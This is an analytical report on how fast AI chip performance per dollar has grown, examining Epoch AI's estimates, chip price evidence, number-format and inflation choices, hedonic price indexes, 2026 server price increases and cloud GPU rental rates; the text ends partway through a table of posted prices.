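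The evidence for the H100's price is better than for most chips, but estimates still range from about $20,000 to $30,000. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of the H100's generation by October 2025, excluding China. That comes to $25,000 each, although both numbers look rounded. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's revenue from these chips at about $126 billion, which would imply roughly $30,000 each. In September 2024, the *Financial Times* quoted SemiAnalysis as saying Nvidia had recently cut the price to between $20,000 and $23,000.

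These differences affect the growth rate because the H100 dominates purchases in the early quarters. If it had cost $25,000 throughout, those purchases would have been better value than Epoch assumed, and the improvement from later chips would have been smaller. The fitted growth rate would then be 42% a year instead of 49%.

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres and for rental. For most of the period, nobody outside the companies could buy these chips, so they had no market price. Epoch AI instead used procurement cost, which is what Google and Amazon pay the companies that help make the chips.

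For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimated this cost in two steps. First, it added up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. It then added the profit of Broadcom, the chip company from which Google buys them:

price to Google = production cost / (1 − Broadcom's margin).

With a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce costs Google $2,500. The TPU v6e, a 2024 chip, had an estimated production cost of $1,600 to $1,900 and a median price to Google of $4,100. For Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip at the time, Epoch used SemiAnalysis's estimate of about $4,000.

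These chips look very cheap next to Nvidia's when compared by procurement cost. By late 2025, the TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and Trainium2 4.4 times as much, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. But Nvidia's prices include its own profit, which Epoch AI estimates at around 75% of revenue. At that margin, a TPU v6e would cost about $7,000 instead of $4,100 and offer about 3.4 times the H100's performance per dollar, which is still more than the GB300.

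Procurement cost may well be the right price for Google, since that is the cash it spends to get the chip. But a customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, which the estimate leaves out.

This choice has had little effect on the trend so far, because TPU v6e and Trainium2 together made up only about 5% of spending at the end of 2025. Nvidia's A100, H100, H20, GB200 and GB300 lines alone give growth of 48% a year, almost the same as for all 24 chips. The small share of TPU v6e and Trainium2 also means that the estimate is not very sensitive to revisions in their sales. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure. Going back to the higher estimate would raise the average for the last quarter of 2025 by less than 2%.

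That could change in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second. If 10% of the spending in the last quarter of 2025 had moved from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, average performance per dollar would have been 15% higher. Some of that increase would come from the fact that the GB300's price includes the chip designer's profit and the TPU v6e's does not.

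### How the measure of speed changes the result

As a rough rule, halving the number of bits in each number doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have contained tensor cores, which are units for the matrix multiplications that make up most AI work. Epoch AI found that the H100 is about 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers with tensor cores as on 32-bit numbers without them.

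The number format can change which chip looks like the best value. In the 2023 update, AMD's RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best performance per dollar for 32-bit numbers, but for 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better.

Tensor cores also explain much of the disagreement between Del Sozzo and colleagues and Epoch's earlier work. At 32 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance per dollar grows 31% a year, and Epoch finds 30%. At 16 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues find 41%, while Epoch finds 30%. Del Sozzo and colleagues use a chip's tensor-core speed if it has tensor cores and its ordinary speed otherwise, whereas Epoch treats the two speeds as separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues also compare only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, while Epoch includes a wider range of hardware.

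For AI work, the combined series is closer to what buyers gained, because most AI software can use tensor cores. But a chipmaker can gain only once from introducing tensor cores or from moving to lower-precision numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit trend includes the gain from moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, because they use the 32-bit speed for GPUs from before 2016, which had no special hardware for 16-bit numbers. They doubt that the past rates will continue, partly because some of these gains are running out. Epoch AI likewise reports that chip designers had made most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025.

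Newer chips can also gain from sparsity, a feature that lets them skip some calculations when half of the numbers are zero. Counting this gain raises the growth rate at 16 bits from 41% to 50% a year. Sparsity works only for data with the right pattern of zeros, so the lower figure is a better guide to general AI work.

The August 2026 estimate measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, which removes the need to choose a single format. The H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. The product is about 15,840 trillion in both cases, so switching to the smaller format doesn't raise the chip's measured performance.

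Without this adjustment, a comparison can easily mix number formats. Epoch AI states that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2016, but delivered 17 times as much computation per dollar. The P100 performed about 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the H100 delivers only about 9 times as much computation per dollar. The ratio is about 17 if the H100 uses 8-bit numbers and the P100 uses 16-bit ones, so the published figure probably mixes the two formats.

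Even the bit-weighted measure is not completely neutral, because it gives the same result for every format only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 is an exception, with 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. Multiplying by the number of bits gives 36,000 trillion at 8 bits and 56,000 trillion at 4 bits, which is 56% more.

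Epoch AI appears to use the 4-bit speed for the GB300, which contains the same kind of GPU. It reports that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. The 4-bit speed gives about that ratio, while the 16-bit speed would give about 130. This choice has a large effect because the GB300 made up more than half of spending at the end of 2025. At its 8-bit speed, the GB300's performance per dollar would be 1.5 times that of the H100 instead of 2.3 times, which is lower than the GB200's 1.8 times. The fitted growth rate for all 24 chips would fall from 49% to about 40% a year.

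Using the 4-bit speed is fair for companies that run their models with 4-bit numbers, but it overstates the improvement for work that needs at least 8 bits.

All of these measures cover only arithmetic, but AI models also need memory. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9% a year, and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory) per dollar grew by about 8%. A model that spends much of its time waiting for data would therefore gain much less from a new chip than the chip's arithmetic speed suggests. Measures of arithmetic speed can also understate a chip's improvement, because they leave out added memory. According to Epoch AI, the H200's extra memory probably added about $4,000 to its price.

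More complete measures can show faster progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. (Inference means running a trained model.) By this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures describe total capacity, not capacity per dollar, but if they cover the same chips and therefore the same spending, the growth factor for performance per dollar was 1.8 times as large by the new index as by 8-bit speed.

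### Inflation and the combined effect of these choices

The studies also treat inflation differently. The August 2026 estimate adjusts prices with the US consumer price index, which raises its growth rate from 45% to 49% a year. The server series uses a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart of Epoch's data on 32-bit speed and launch prices, adjusts for consumer price inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues make no adjustment, so that readers can choose their own index.

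Some of the results are therefore closer than they first appear. The August estimate is 45% after adjusting for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit estimate is 41% before adjustment, and would be about 45% after it if inflation was 3% a year.

Whether and how to adjust for inflation depends on the purpose. A company with a fixed budget in dollars needs the unadjusted rate, because the number of chips it can buy depends on their price in dollars. Adjusting by consumer prices is more useful for comparing chips with other things people could buy. Adjusting by an industry index compares chips only with other products in the same industry.

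The table below shows how the August 2026 estimate changes with different choices. The 45% figure is Epoch AI's. The others come from fitting the same kind of trend to Epoch AI's rounded quarterly figures, a method that also reproduces the published 49%.

| Change to the August 2026 estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| No adjustment for inflation | 45% |
| Only Nvidia's five main chip lines | 48% |
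| H100 at $25,000 throughout | 42% |
| GB300 at its 8-bit speed | 40% |
| Both of the previous two changes | 33% |
| Equal weight for each chip listed separately | 86% |

The last row shows why equal weights can be misleading over a short period. The quarterly figures list seven chips or chip lines separately, and equal weighting makes the TPU v6e and Trainium2 count as much as the H100. Both enter the data at a very low procurement cost, so the average jumps when they are added, even though hardly anyone was buying them at first. In the third quarter of 2024, the TPU v6e accounted for about 0.5% of spending. Equal weighting distorts the trend less in a study with hundreds of chips over 15 years, since no single chip can change it much.

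Changing both the H100's price and the GB300's speed lowers the growth rate to 33%, the same as in Epoch's 2022 study, so the 49% estimate is weak evidence that long-run progress has sped up. The 33% figure could still be wrong, because an H100 price of $25,000 is at the low end of the evidence for 2023, when chips were scarce, and some buyers do use 4-bit numbers.

### Long-run progress and current costs

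Purchase prices are most useful for questions about investment over many years. The studies of 32-bit performance cover different periods and samples, but most find that performance per dollar grew by 30% to 40% a year. At these rates, it grows more than 50-fold in 15 years, so a 20% error in one chip's price matters little over that period. Someone estimating how much hardware a given investment could buy in 2035 would do better to start from these studies than from a few years of rental prices, while allowing for the one-off gains that are running out.

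Studies that use purchase prices are a much poorer guide to what computing costs a user today. Our World in Data notes that its figures leave out electricity, cooling and buildings. The other studies also leave out these costs, along with others that rent covers, such as interest and idle time.

The speeds are theoretical maximums too. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that training an AI model typically uses 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed. If that share stayed constant, it would not affect the growth rate. But a company whose software uses 50% of an H100's peak speed and 35% of a GB300's would get 1.6 times as much performance per dollar from the newer chip, rather than 2.3 times.

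New purchases are also better value than the chips already in use. Across all the chips in Epoch AI's data from 2023 to 2025, average performance per dollar was 31% lower than for chips bought in the final quarter. The data count chips when companies buy them, which can be some time before the chips are running.

None of the growth estimates covers 2026. Because its later sales estimates were incomplete, Epoch AI ended its series with the last quarter of 2025, just before H100 rents rose in early 2026.

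## Price changes during a chip's sales life

A chip can stay on sale for years, as the H100 has. A study that uses a single price from around the chip's launch leaves out any later changes. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because there is little public evidence of how the purchase prices of AI chips change.

### Why price changes go unrecorded

AI servers rarely have a public price. In *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) explains that each order combines chips, storage, networking and installation differently, so buyers ask for a quote and negotiate. The agreed price appears in a quotation or contract that outsiders don't normally see. A seller can therefore give one customer 15% off without changing any published price.

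Selling chips inside servers hides price changes too. Suppose a server costs $300,000, including $200,000 for the chips. If the chips become 10% cheaper and the other parts 20% more expensive, the server still costs $300,000. A researcher who follows only the server's price would miss both changes.

Payment terms can also change while the price stays the same. Lenovo's chief financial officer told Yicai that some customers who used to want 30 days to pay now pay in full in advance to make sure they get their servers. At 10% interest, paying six months before delivery instead of one month after raises the buyer's cost by about 6%.

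Chipmakers sometimes leave an old chip's price unchanged and launch a better chip at about the same price. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives an example from Intel's desktop processors. Intel launched the i5-6400 at $182 in 2015 and its replacement, the i5-7400, at $182 in 2017. The new chip had the same number of cores and an 11% higher base clock speed, so computing became cheaper even though neither chip's price had changed.

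### Intel's sticky prices

This way of pricing probably distorted US statistics on processors for years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Producer Price Index tracks the prices that US producers charge. For processors, the bureau used a matched-model index, which follows the same product from one period to the next and averages the price changes.

A matched-model index works well if sellers cut the prices of old chips when better ones come out. If a new chip launches at the same price as the old one but is twice as fast, the old chip's price has to halve for it to stay competitive. An index that tracks the old chip then correctly shows a 50% fall in the price of computing. If the old chip's price doesn't change, the index shows no change.

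Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel had largely stopped marking down its old chips. They collected Intel's wholesale price lists from 1999 to 2013, which covered 373 desktop processors introduced from 2000 onwards. Intel cut the price of every model from 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of its launch. It did so for about 60% of models from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012.

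The official index's decline slowed at the same time. The index fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Processors had kept improving, so Byrne and colleagues suspected that the index was inaccurate.

As an alternative, they built a hedonic index, which uses regression to separate changes in price from changes in quality. For each pair of adjacent years, they fitted the equation

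ln(price) = a + b ln(performance) + dD + error,

where D is 0 for prices from the first year and 1 for prices from the second. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip. The coefficient d measures how the price of a chip with a given performance changed between the two years, and the index changes by e^d − 1. For 2011–2012, for example, d was −0.45, which means a fall of about 36%. Chaining the yearly changes together gives the full index.

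This method can use prices from different chips, so it captures the improvement when a faster chip launches at an old chip's price. Byrne and colleagues measured performance with benchmark scores from SPEC, an industry body that tests how quickly computers finish standard tasks. They found scores for 177 of the processors.

The preferred version uses only the prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale. The table compares average yearly price changes under different methods.

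| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, benchmark scores, first four quarters | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, benchmark scores, all quarters | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, first four quarters | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The methods give roughly the same results for the years when Intel was cutting the prices of its old chips, but they diverge after it stopped. A price that falls 6% a year is at 78% of its original level after four years, compared with 11% for a price that falls 42% a year.

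### Why Byrne and colleagues used early prices

Nobody outside Intel knows why its posted prices stopped falling. Intel may have charged the same price for older chips to earn more from them, or it may have kept cutting prices through private discounts and stopped updating its list. Retail prices continued to follow the posted ones, which suggests that small buyers got no private discounts, though large buyers may have received them. Byrne and colleagues cite a report that Intel gave the computer maker Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

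Using a chip's early prices helps whether or not customers paid the later posted prices. If hidden discounts grow as a chip ages, its early prices contain the smallest error. If customers did pay the posted prices, few would have bought an old chip when a better one cost the same. A regression on all quarters would still give the old chip's price as much weight as the new one's, because Intel doesn't publish the sales by model needed to adjust the weights.

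If Intel's launch discounts had grown over the years, its early prices would have hidden that too. Nvidia's launch prices have the same weakness.

### How large the missed decline was

The official estimate of a 6% annual price decline was almost certainly too low, since all four hedonic indexes in the paper fell by at least 12% a year from 2009 to 2013. The true rate is much less certain because the estimates depend heavily on how quality is measured. The estimated decline is 42% a year using benchmark scores, but 14% using technical characteristics such as clock speed and the number of cores. Byrne and colleagues trust the benchmarks more. Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because the chips were getting too hot, and Intel then improved performance in ways that the technical characteristics capture poorly.

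The 42% also doesn't mean that the cost of a unit of performance fell by 42%. In the regressions for 2009–2013, b is between 2.6 and 2.9, so a chip with a 10% higher score cost about 28% more. Suppose a new chip is 20% faster than the old one and costs the same. Its price per unit of performance is 17% lower, but with b at 2.6 the hedonic index falls by 38%, because buyers at the time would have paid about 61% more for the extra speed.

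The studies of AI chips divide speed by price, which is equivalent to setting b to 1, so their growth rates are not comparable with Intel's 42%.

Adams and Sawyer's data allow a rougher check, over a longer period and with a different benchmark, PassMark. Among Intel processors that cost $200 to $299, the average PassMark score rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or about 11% to 12% a year. The cost of a unit of performance therefore fell by roughly 10% a year, which is faster than the official 6% but far slower than 42%.

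### The Bureau's change of method

The Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to a hedonic method for desktop processors with its data for January 2018. Its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) describes a regression much like that of Byrne and colleagues, except that it compares adjacent quarters and can include technical characteristics as well as a benchmark. The regression always includes the PassMark score. Each quarter, the Bureau chooses the other variables by testing which combination best predicts prices held out of the regression.

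The first result, from 81 observations, was a price increase of 0.7%, with a standard error of about six percentage points. The increase therefore could not be distinguished from no change or from a fall of several percent. Adams and Sawyer later used simulations to compare hedonic methods and found that a simple regression of this type was the most reliable for such small samples, although it may be more biased than complex ones.

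By January 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics was also using hedonic estimates for notebook and server processors. It then added a small correction for an error that arises when converting logarithms back into prices (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors*, 2024).

Prices became even stickier after the period Byrne and colleagues studied. In Adams and Sawyer's data, no continuing Intel desktop processor changed price between the second quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2018. A strict matched-model index would have stayed flat for almost three years. Adams and Sawyer add that studies of mobile phones and cloud computing have found the same kind of pricing.

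A matched-model index of AI chips would probably fail for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell by only 7% a year from 2023 to 2025, while the price of computing across all chips sold fell by about 31% a year, both before adjusting for inflation.

### What launch prices miss

Studies based on launch prices don't have this problem, because they compare new chips with older ones. They resemble the early-price index that Byrne and colleagues preferred, but they leave out any change in a chip's price after launch.

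Suppose chip A launches at a price of 100. Two years later, chip B launches at the same price with twice the speed, and its maker then cuts chip B's price by 10% a year.

| Year | Cheapest chip | Its price | Its speed | Actual cost per unit of speed | Cost at launch prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | B | 100 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | B | 90 | 2 | 45 | 50 |
| 4 | B | 81 | 2 | 40.5 | 50 |

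Between the two launches, the cost of computing falls by 29% a year at both actual and launch prices. Over the full four years, it falls by 20% a year at actual prices but only 16% at launch prices.

The size of the error depends on the length of the period. Let k be the chip's price at the end of the period divided by its launch price, and T the length of the period in years. Then

actual yearly change factor = recorded yearly change factor × k^(1/T).

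In the example, the recorded yearly factor is 0.841 and k is 0.81, so the actual factor over the four-year period is 0.841 × 0.81^(1/4) = 0.798. Over 15 years, the same missed price cut would lower the yearly factor by only 1.4%. Most price cuts therefore have little effect on trends measured since 2006, but they are too large to ignore in studies of the last three or four years.

The error also disappears when the next chip launches. If chip C launches at the end of year 4 at a price of 100 and is four times as fast as chip A, the cost per unit of speed is 25 in both series. A launch-price study is most accurate if it begins and ends with a launch.

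Missed price increases have the opposite effect. If B's price rose by 10% a year after its launch, it would be 121 in year 4. The actual cost of computing would then have fallen by 12% a year, but the launch-price series would still show a fall of 16% a year.

### Release prices and tracked prices of graphics cards

A study of graphics cards found that launch prices overstated progress, unlike in the example. *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compared trends in release prices with trends in the prices at which shops and resellers later sold the same cards. FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second.

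The tracked prices came from PassMark's website, which had 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. For both kinds of price, AI Impacts looked for the cheapest computing available at each time, then fitted an exponential trend. It left out the lowest 5% of the tracked prices because some were brief offers on very few cards. The table shows how fast the price of computing fell, adjusted for inflation. Fused multiply-add is the combined operation that tensor cores perform.

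| Type of operation | Yearly fall, release prices | Yearly fall, tracked prices | Years for a tenfold fall, release prices | Years for a tenfold fall, tracked prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 17% | 13% | 12.5 | 17 |
| 16-bit | 26% | 21% | 8 | 10 |
| 16-bit fused multiply-add | 46% | 40% | 4 | 4.5 |

Tracked prices fell more slowly than release prices in all three cases. For 32-bit operations, the release prices start in 2007 and the tracked prices in 2011. Starting both in 2011 lengthens the time for a tenfold fall in release prices from 12.5 to 13.5 years. Prices also rose in 2017, which AI Impacts attributes to demand from cryptocurrency miners. This rise appears only in the tracked prices, but ending them in 2016 still gives 16 years for a tenfold fall. The different start dates and the 2017 rise therefore explain only part of the gap.

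The starting point probably explains some of the rest. At the beginning of 2011, the cheapest computing cost somewhat less at tracked prices than at release prices, so the tracked series had less far to fall. The same thing happens in the example with chips A and B if chip A's price also falls by 10% a year and the study covers the two years from just before B's launch to the launch of chip C. The actual cost of computing then falls from 81 to 25, or 44% a year, while at launch prices it falls from 100 to 25, or 50% a year.

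If every chip loses value at the same rate while on sale, these errors tend to cancel out over a long period. The trends differ when price cuts become larger or smaller over the years, or when the study starts and ends at different points in the chips' lives.

AI Impacts considers its tracked prices the better guide to what people paid. They are useful evidence on gaming cards but weaker evidence on data-centre chips. The prices seem to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, with no record of how many cards were available at each price. A company that orders thousands of H100s negotiates under very different conditions. Still, the results show that adding later prices can slow a trend as well as speed it up.

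### Purchase prices of AI chips from 2023 to 2026

For AI chips, the available prices are too few and too mixed to repeat this comparison. The next table lists the main figures in rough date order. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and Hashrate Index's are asking prices.

| Date | Product | Price per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | A100 module | $10,000–15,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2023 | H100 module | $30,000 | Epoch AI |
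| September 2024 | H100 | $20,000–23,000 | SemiAnalysis, quoted in the *Financial Times* |
| 2024–2025 | GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | H100 module | $26,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | Epoch AI |
| Autumn 2026 | H100 on a new eight-chip board | $22,375 | Hashrate Index |
| Autumn 2026 | H100 in a new server | $40,555 | Hashrate Index |
| Autumn 2026 | B300 in a new server | $68,035 | Hashrate Index |

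The A100 has no usable price history, because its 2020 launch price was for a complete server and the later estimate is for a bare module.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that the H100's price fell 13% over two years. The SemiAnalysis figure would mean a fall of 23% to 33% from the 2023 price by September 2024. But Philpot found that the retail price hardly changed between mid-2024 and early 2026. These findings may all be correct, because Nvidia can give large customers discounts that resellers don't get. The autumn 2026 price of the eight-chip board is close to the SemiAnalysis figure, which gives some support to a larger cut. The price that large buyers paid for an H100 probably fell by between an eighth and a third after 2023.

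Uncertainty about the H100's price has little effect on Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year. Refitting the trend with the H100 at $30,000 throughout gives 48%. Refitting it with a drop to $21,500 in the last quarter of 2024, in line with the SemiAnalysis figure, gives 51%. By the end of 2025, hardly any spending still went to the H100.

Later price cuts would matter much more for Blackwell chips, whose prices Epoch AI holds constant. If buyers had received a further 10% off both the GB200 and the GB300 in the last quarter of 2025, average performance per dollar for that quarter would have been 9% higher than Epoch AI calculated. Outsiders would find it hard to detect a discount of that size, because the published price range for the GB300 is almost 30% wide.

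### The rise in server prices in 2026

Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, reports that server makers had notified some of Nvidia's largest customers of price increases, in many cases of more than 15%, on servers shipping from early 2027. The server makers supply data-centre operators such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The increases apply to systems with Grace Blackwell chips, such as the GB300, and with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation.

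The cause was the price of memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in servers, and could not keep up with demand. According to Yicai, the contract price of server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and the research firm TrendForce expected it to rise about another 270% in 2026. Server DRAM would then be about six times as expensive as in mid-2025.

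The effect on a server's price depends on memory's original share of that price. Assuming memory made up 5% of the price of a GPU server and 40% of the price of an ordinary server, a sixfold increase in memory prices would raise the GPU server's price by 25% and triple the ordinary server's. Faisal (2026), in *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, cites similar figures from one person familiar with the market, with GPU servers up by at least 20% to 30% and servers without GPUs at least tripling in price.

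Server racks at one point became 2% to 3% more expensive each week for one GPU cloud company, according to an executive quoted in 衡宇 (2026), *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元*, a summary of several news reports for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Five weeks at that pace would raise the price by 10% to 16%. According to the article, some GB300 and Vera Rubin systems will become about 17% more expensive. The price of a Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs would rise from about $7 million to about $8 million, or from $97,000 to $111,000 per GPU.

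ICTjournal's *Serveurs IA* (2026) reports that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were asking for up to 45% more for servers, sometimes months after agreeing a deal. In one case that has gone to court, XTX Markets, a British trading firm, ordered 1,680 servers with Nvidia GPUs from Dell for about $549 million, or $327,000 each. It also paid about $5 million extra to fix the price, according to Yicai. Dell later asked for another $62 million to $70 million because parts had become more expensive, which would raise the price to between $364,000 and $368,000 per server.

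XTX put $70 million into an escrow account so that deliveries could continue, and an Irish court was due to hear the case in December 2026. XTX and Dell won't know the final price until the dispute is over. A researcher who saw the signed contract in confidence may therefore have recorded a price 10% to 11% too low.

Some sellers' standard terms allow this kind of increase. Dell's terms of November 2026 let it change the price of an accepted order at any time before shipping, unless the customer has a separate agreement. In February, HPE reduced the time some server quotes were valid from 30 days to 14 and reserved the right to change prices before delivery. It later relaxed both rules for its resale partners, but guaranteed the price only on orders below $1 million. Large AI orders, which count most in a spending-weighted average, are far above that limit.

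These increases come from the cost of parts, so they are consistent with Nvidia's account of keeping its prices fixed when demand jumps. Part of the extra money pays for memory elsewhere in the server, so the increases don't show how much the price of the chip itself has risen. A study that uses module prices could correctly report a smaller increase than the buyer of a complete server faces.

A buyer who pays 17% more loses about five months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, or about seven months at the long-run rate of 32%. A study that kept using the original prices would miss this. If such a study found growth of 49% a year over the four years to early 2027, but every buyer at the end was paying 17% more than it assumed, the actual growth rate would be 43%.

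The increase also raises the rent a cloud provider needs to charge for new servers. But a provider that has already agreed on a rental price for several years can't pass the increase on to its customers. Yicai points out that this is a particular risk for neoclouds, which often borrow to buy their servers and repay the loans from rental income.

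## Prices that cloud providers publish

Sellers of AI servers negotiate most of their prices in private, but cloud providers post their on-demand rates on the web. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of those pages, so researchers can reconstruct years of rental prices. Economists first did this for cloud servers that run on general-purpose processors. Their estimates of the price change range from a fall of about 20% a year to a slight rise. The estimates differ partly because the economists measured quality differently, and partly because posted prices change rarely but by large amounts.

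### Ordinary cloud servers

*The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) uses 4,079 of Amazon's quarterly on-demand prices from 2009 to 2016, covering 55 types of server in Virginia, California and Oregon. For each pair of neighbouring quarters, it uses a hedonic regression of price on processing power, memory, disk space, operating system and region. Chaining the results gives an index that falls from 100 in early 2009 to 48.7 in late 2016.

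Byrne and colleagues report that prices fell by an average of 6.9% a year, with declines of 5.1% a year up to the end of 2013 and 10.5% a year from the start of 2014. Their quarterly index implies faster declines. It fell from 100 to 48.7 in seven and three-quarter years, which is a compound decline of 8.9% a year. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2016, it fell from 78.0 to 48.7, or 14.5% a year.

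The index did not change in 20 of the 31 quarters. Prices dropped 28% in early 2014 and 13% in early 2016, and these two drops account for about two-thirds of the decline. The measured trend therefore depends heavily on the starting date. Starting in the last quarter of 2013 gives the 14.5% above, but starting one quarter later, just after the 28% drop, gives 5.0% a year.

Amazon's posted prices changed little during the 2014 drop because the company replaced most of its server types with better ones at similar prices. The drop appears only after adjusting for quality. Microsoft had just begun to publish its cloud prices, and Google did so later that year. Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon's large price declines were partly a response to this competition.

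The index leaves out reserved servers and volume discounts. Customers who moved to these cheaper terms as they gained experience probably saw their costs fall faster than the index for a while. The regressions also give every price equal weight, because Amazon doesn't publish sales by server type.

Coyle and Nguyen (2020), in *Cloud Computing, Cross-Border Data Flows and New Challenges for Measurement in Economics*, also conclude that quality-adjusted prices fell rapidly and that official statistics missed the decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, explains that Coyle and Nguyen had too few observations for a hedonic regression. They instead divided Amazon's prices by its "compute unit", the company's own measure of processing power. Their data cover two sizes of server in the United Kingdom from early 2010 to autumn 2018. *Measurement issues in the digital economy*, a summary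 by ESCoE, the British research centre behind the project, puts the decline at up to 5.5% a quarter, or about 20% a year at the top of the range.

Dividing price by performance tends to give a faster decline than a hedonic index when processors improve more than the rest of the server. In the regressions by Byrne and colleagues, the median coefficient is 0.21 for processing power and 0.63 for memory. A server with twice the processing power and the same memory cost about 16% more (2^0.21 = 1.16). If Amazon had doubled the processing power without changing the price, the price per compute unit would have fallen by 50%, but the hedonic index by only 14%. If Amazon had doubled the memory as well, the hedonic index would have fallen by 44%. The price per compute unit suits customers whose work depends only on processor speed, while the hedonic index suits those who also need memory.

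Steven Sawyer and Claire O'Bryan at the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested a hedonic method on cloud servers in 2023. They used Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's prices from spring 2017 to spring 2019 and, like Byrne and colleagues, compared neighbouring quarters. Zhu describes their work as exploratory and says the Bureau might adopt it.

Amazon's quality-adjusted price changed in only two of the eight quarterly comparisons, falling by about 3% in early 2018 and rising by about 7% later that year. This works out to a rise of 2% a year. Microsoft's rose by 1.5% to 4% a year, depending on how the regression measures processor speed. None of these increases is statistically distinguishable from no change. Google changed neither its products nor its prices for almost two years.

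The study's flat result is consistent with the earlier declines, because a two-year period can easily fall between two large price drops. Amazon's index, for example, was also flat from early 2014 to late 2015.

### The H100's posted price

Posted prices of AI chips have also moved in steps. On 1 June 2025, Amazon cut its on-demand rate for the H100 by 44%. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) also lists cuts of 33% for the A100 and 25% for the H200. Amazon's H100 rate is now $6.88. If it has not changed since the cut, the earlier rate was about $12.29, the same as Microsoft still charges.

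AWS attributed the cut to economies of scale, but said in the same announcement that demand for GPUs had outpaced supply. Competition probably contributed too. AWS had begun renting out Nvidia's newer B200 two weeks earlier, and many neoclouds charge much less than the hyperscalers.

Amazon's on-demand rate fell by 44% between May 2025 and May 2026, but the whole fall came from a single cut made by July 2025. Measured from July 2025, the rate did not change. Measured over three years, the same cut would look like a steady decline of 18% a year.

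Amazon's reserved blocks became more expensive over the same period. A worked example on the company's price page, dated March 2025, uses a rate of $31.464 an hour for an eight-H100 server, or $3.93 per chip. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* notes that the 2025 cuts did not apply to these blocks. Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s AWS raises prices on its EC2 Capacity Blocks GPU-reservation service* (2026) reports a 15% increase in January 2026. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reports another increase, of about 20%, from 1 July. In August, AWS listed the H100 at $5.19 an hour in US regions.

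The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand rate twice in 2026. *Nebius Pockets a GPU Rental Hike as Its 'Neo-Cloud' Story Shifts* (2026), from early June, reports an increase from $2.95 to $3.85 for the H100. *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that rates for selected Nvidia chips would rise by another 17% to 21% on 1 October. Nebius' price list, *AI Cloud pricing*, now shows $4.50 for the H100, 17% more than $3.85.

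The table compares these prices with earlier ones, in dollars per chip-hour.

| Posted price | Earlier price | Later price (October 2026 unless noted) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, H100 on demand | about $12.29 (May 2025) | $6.88 | −44% |
| Amazon, H100 in a reserved block | $3.93 (March 2025) | $5.19 (August 2026) | +32% |
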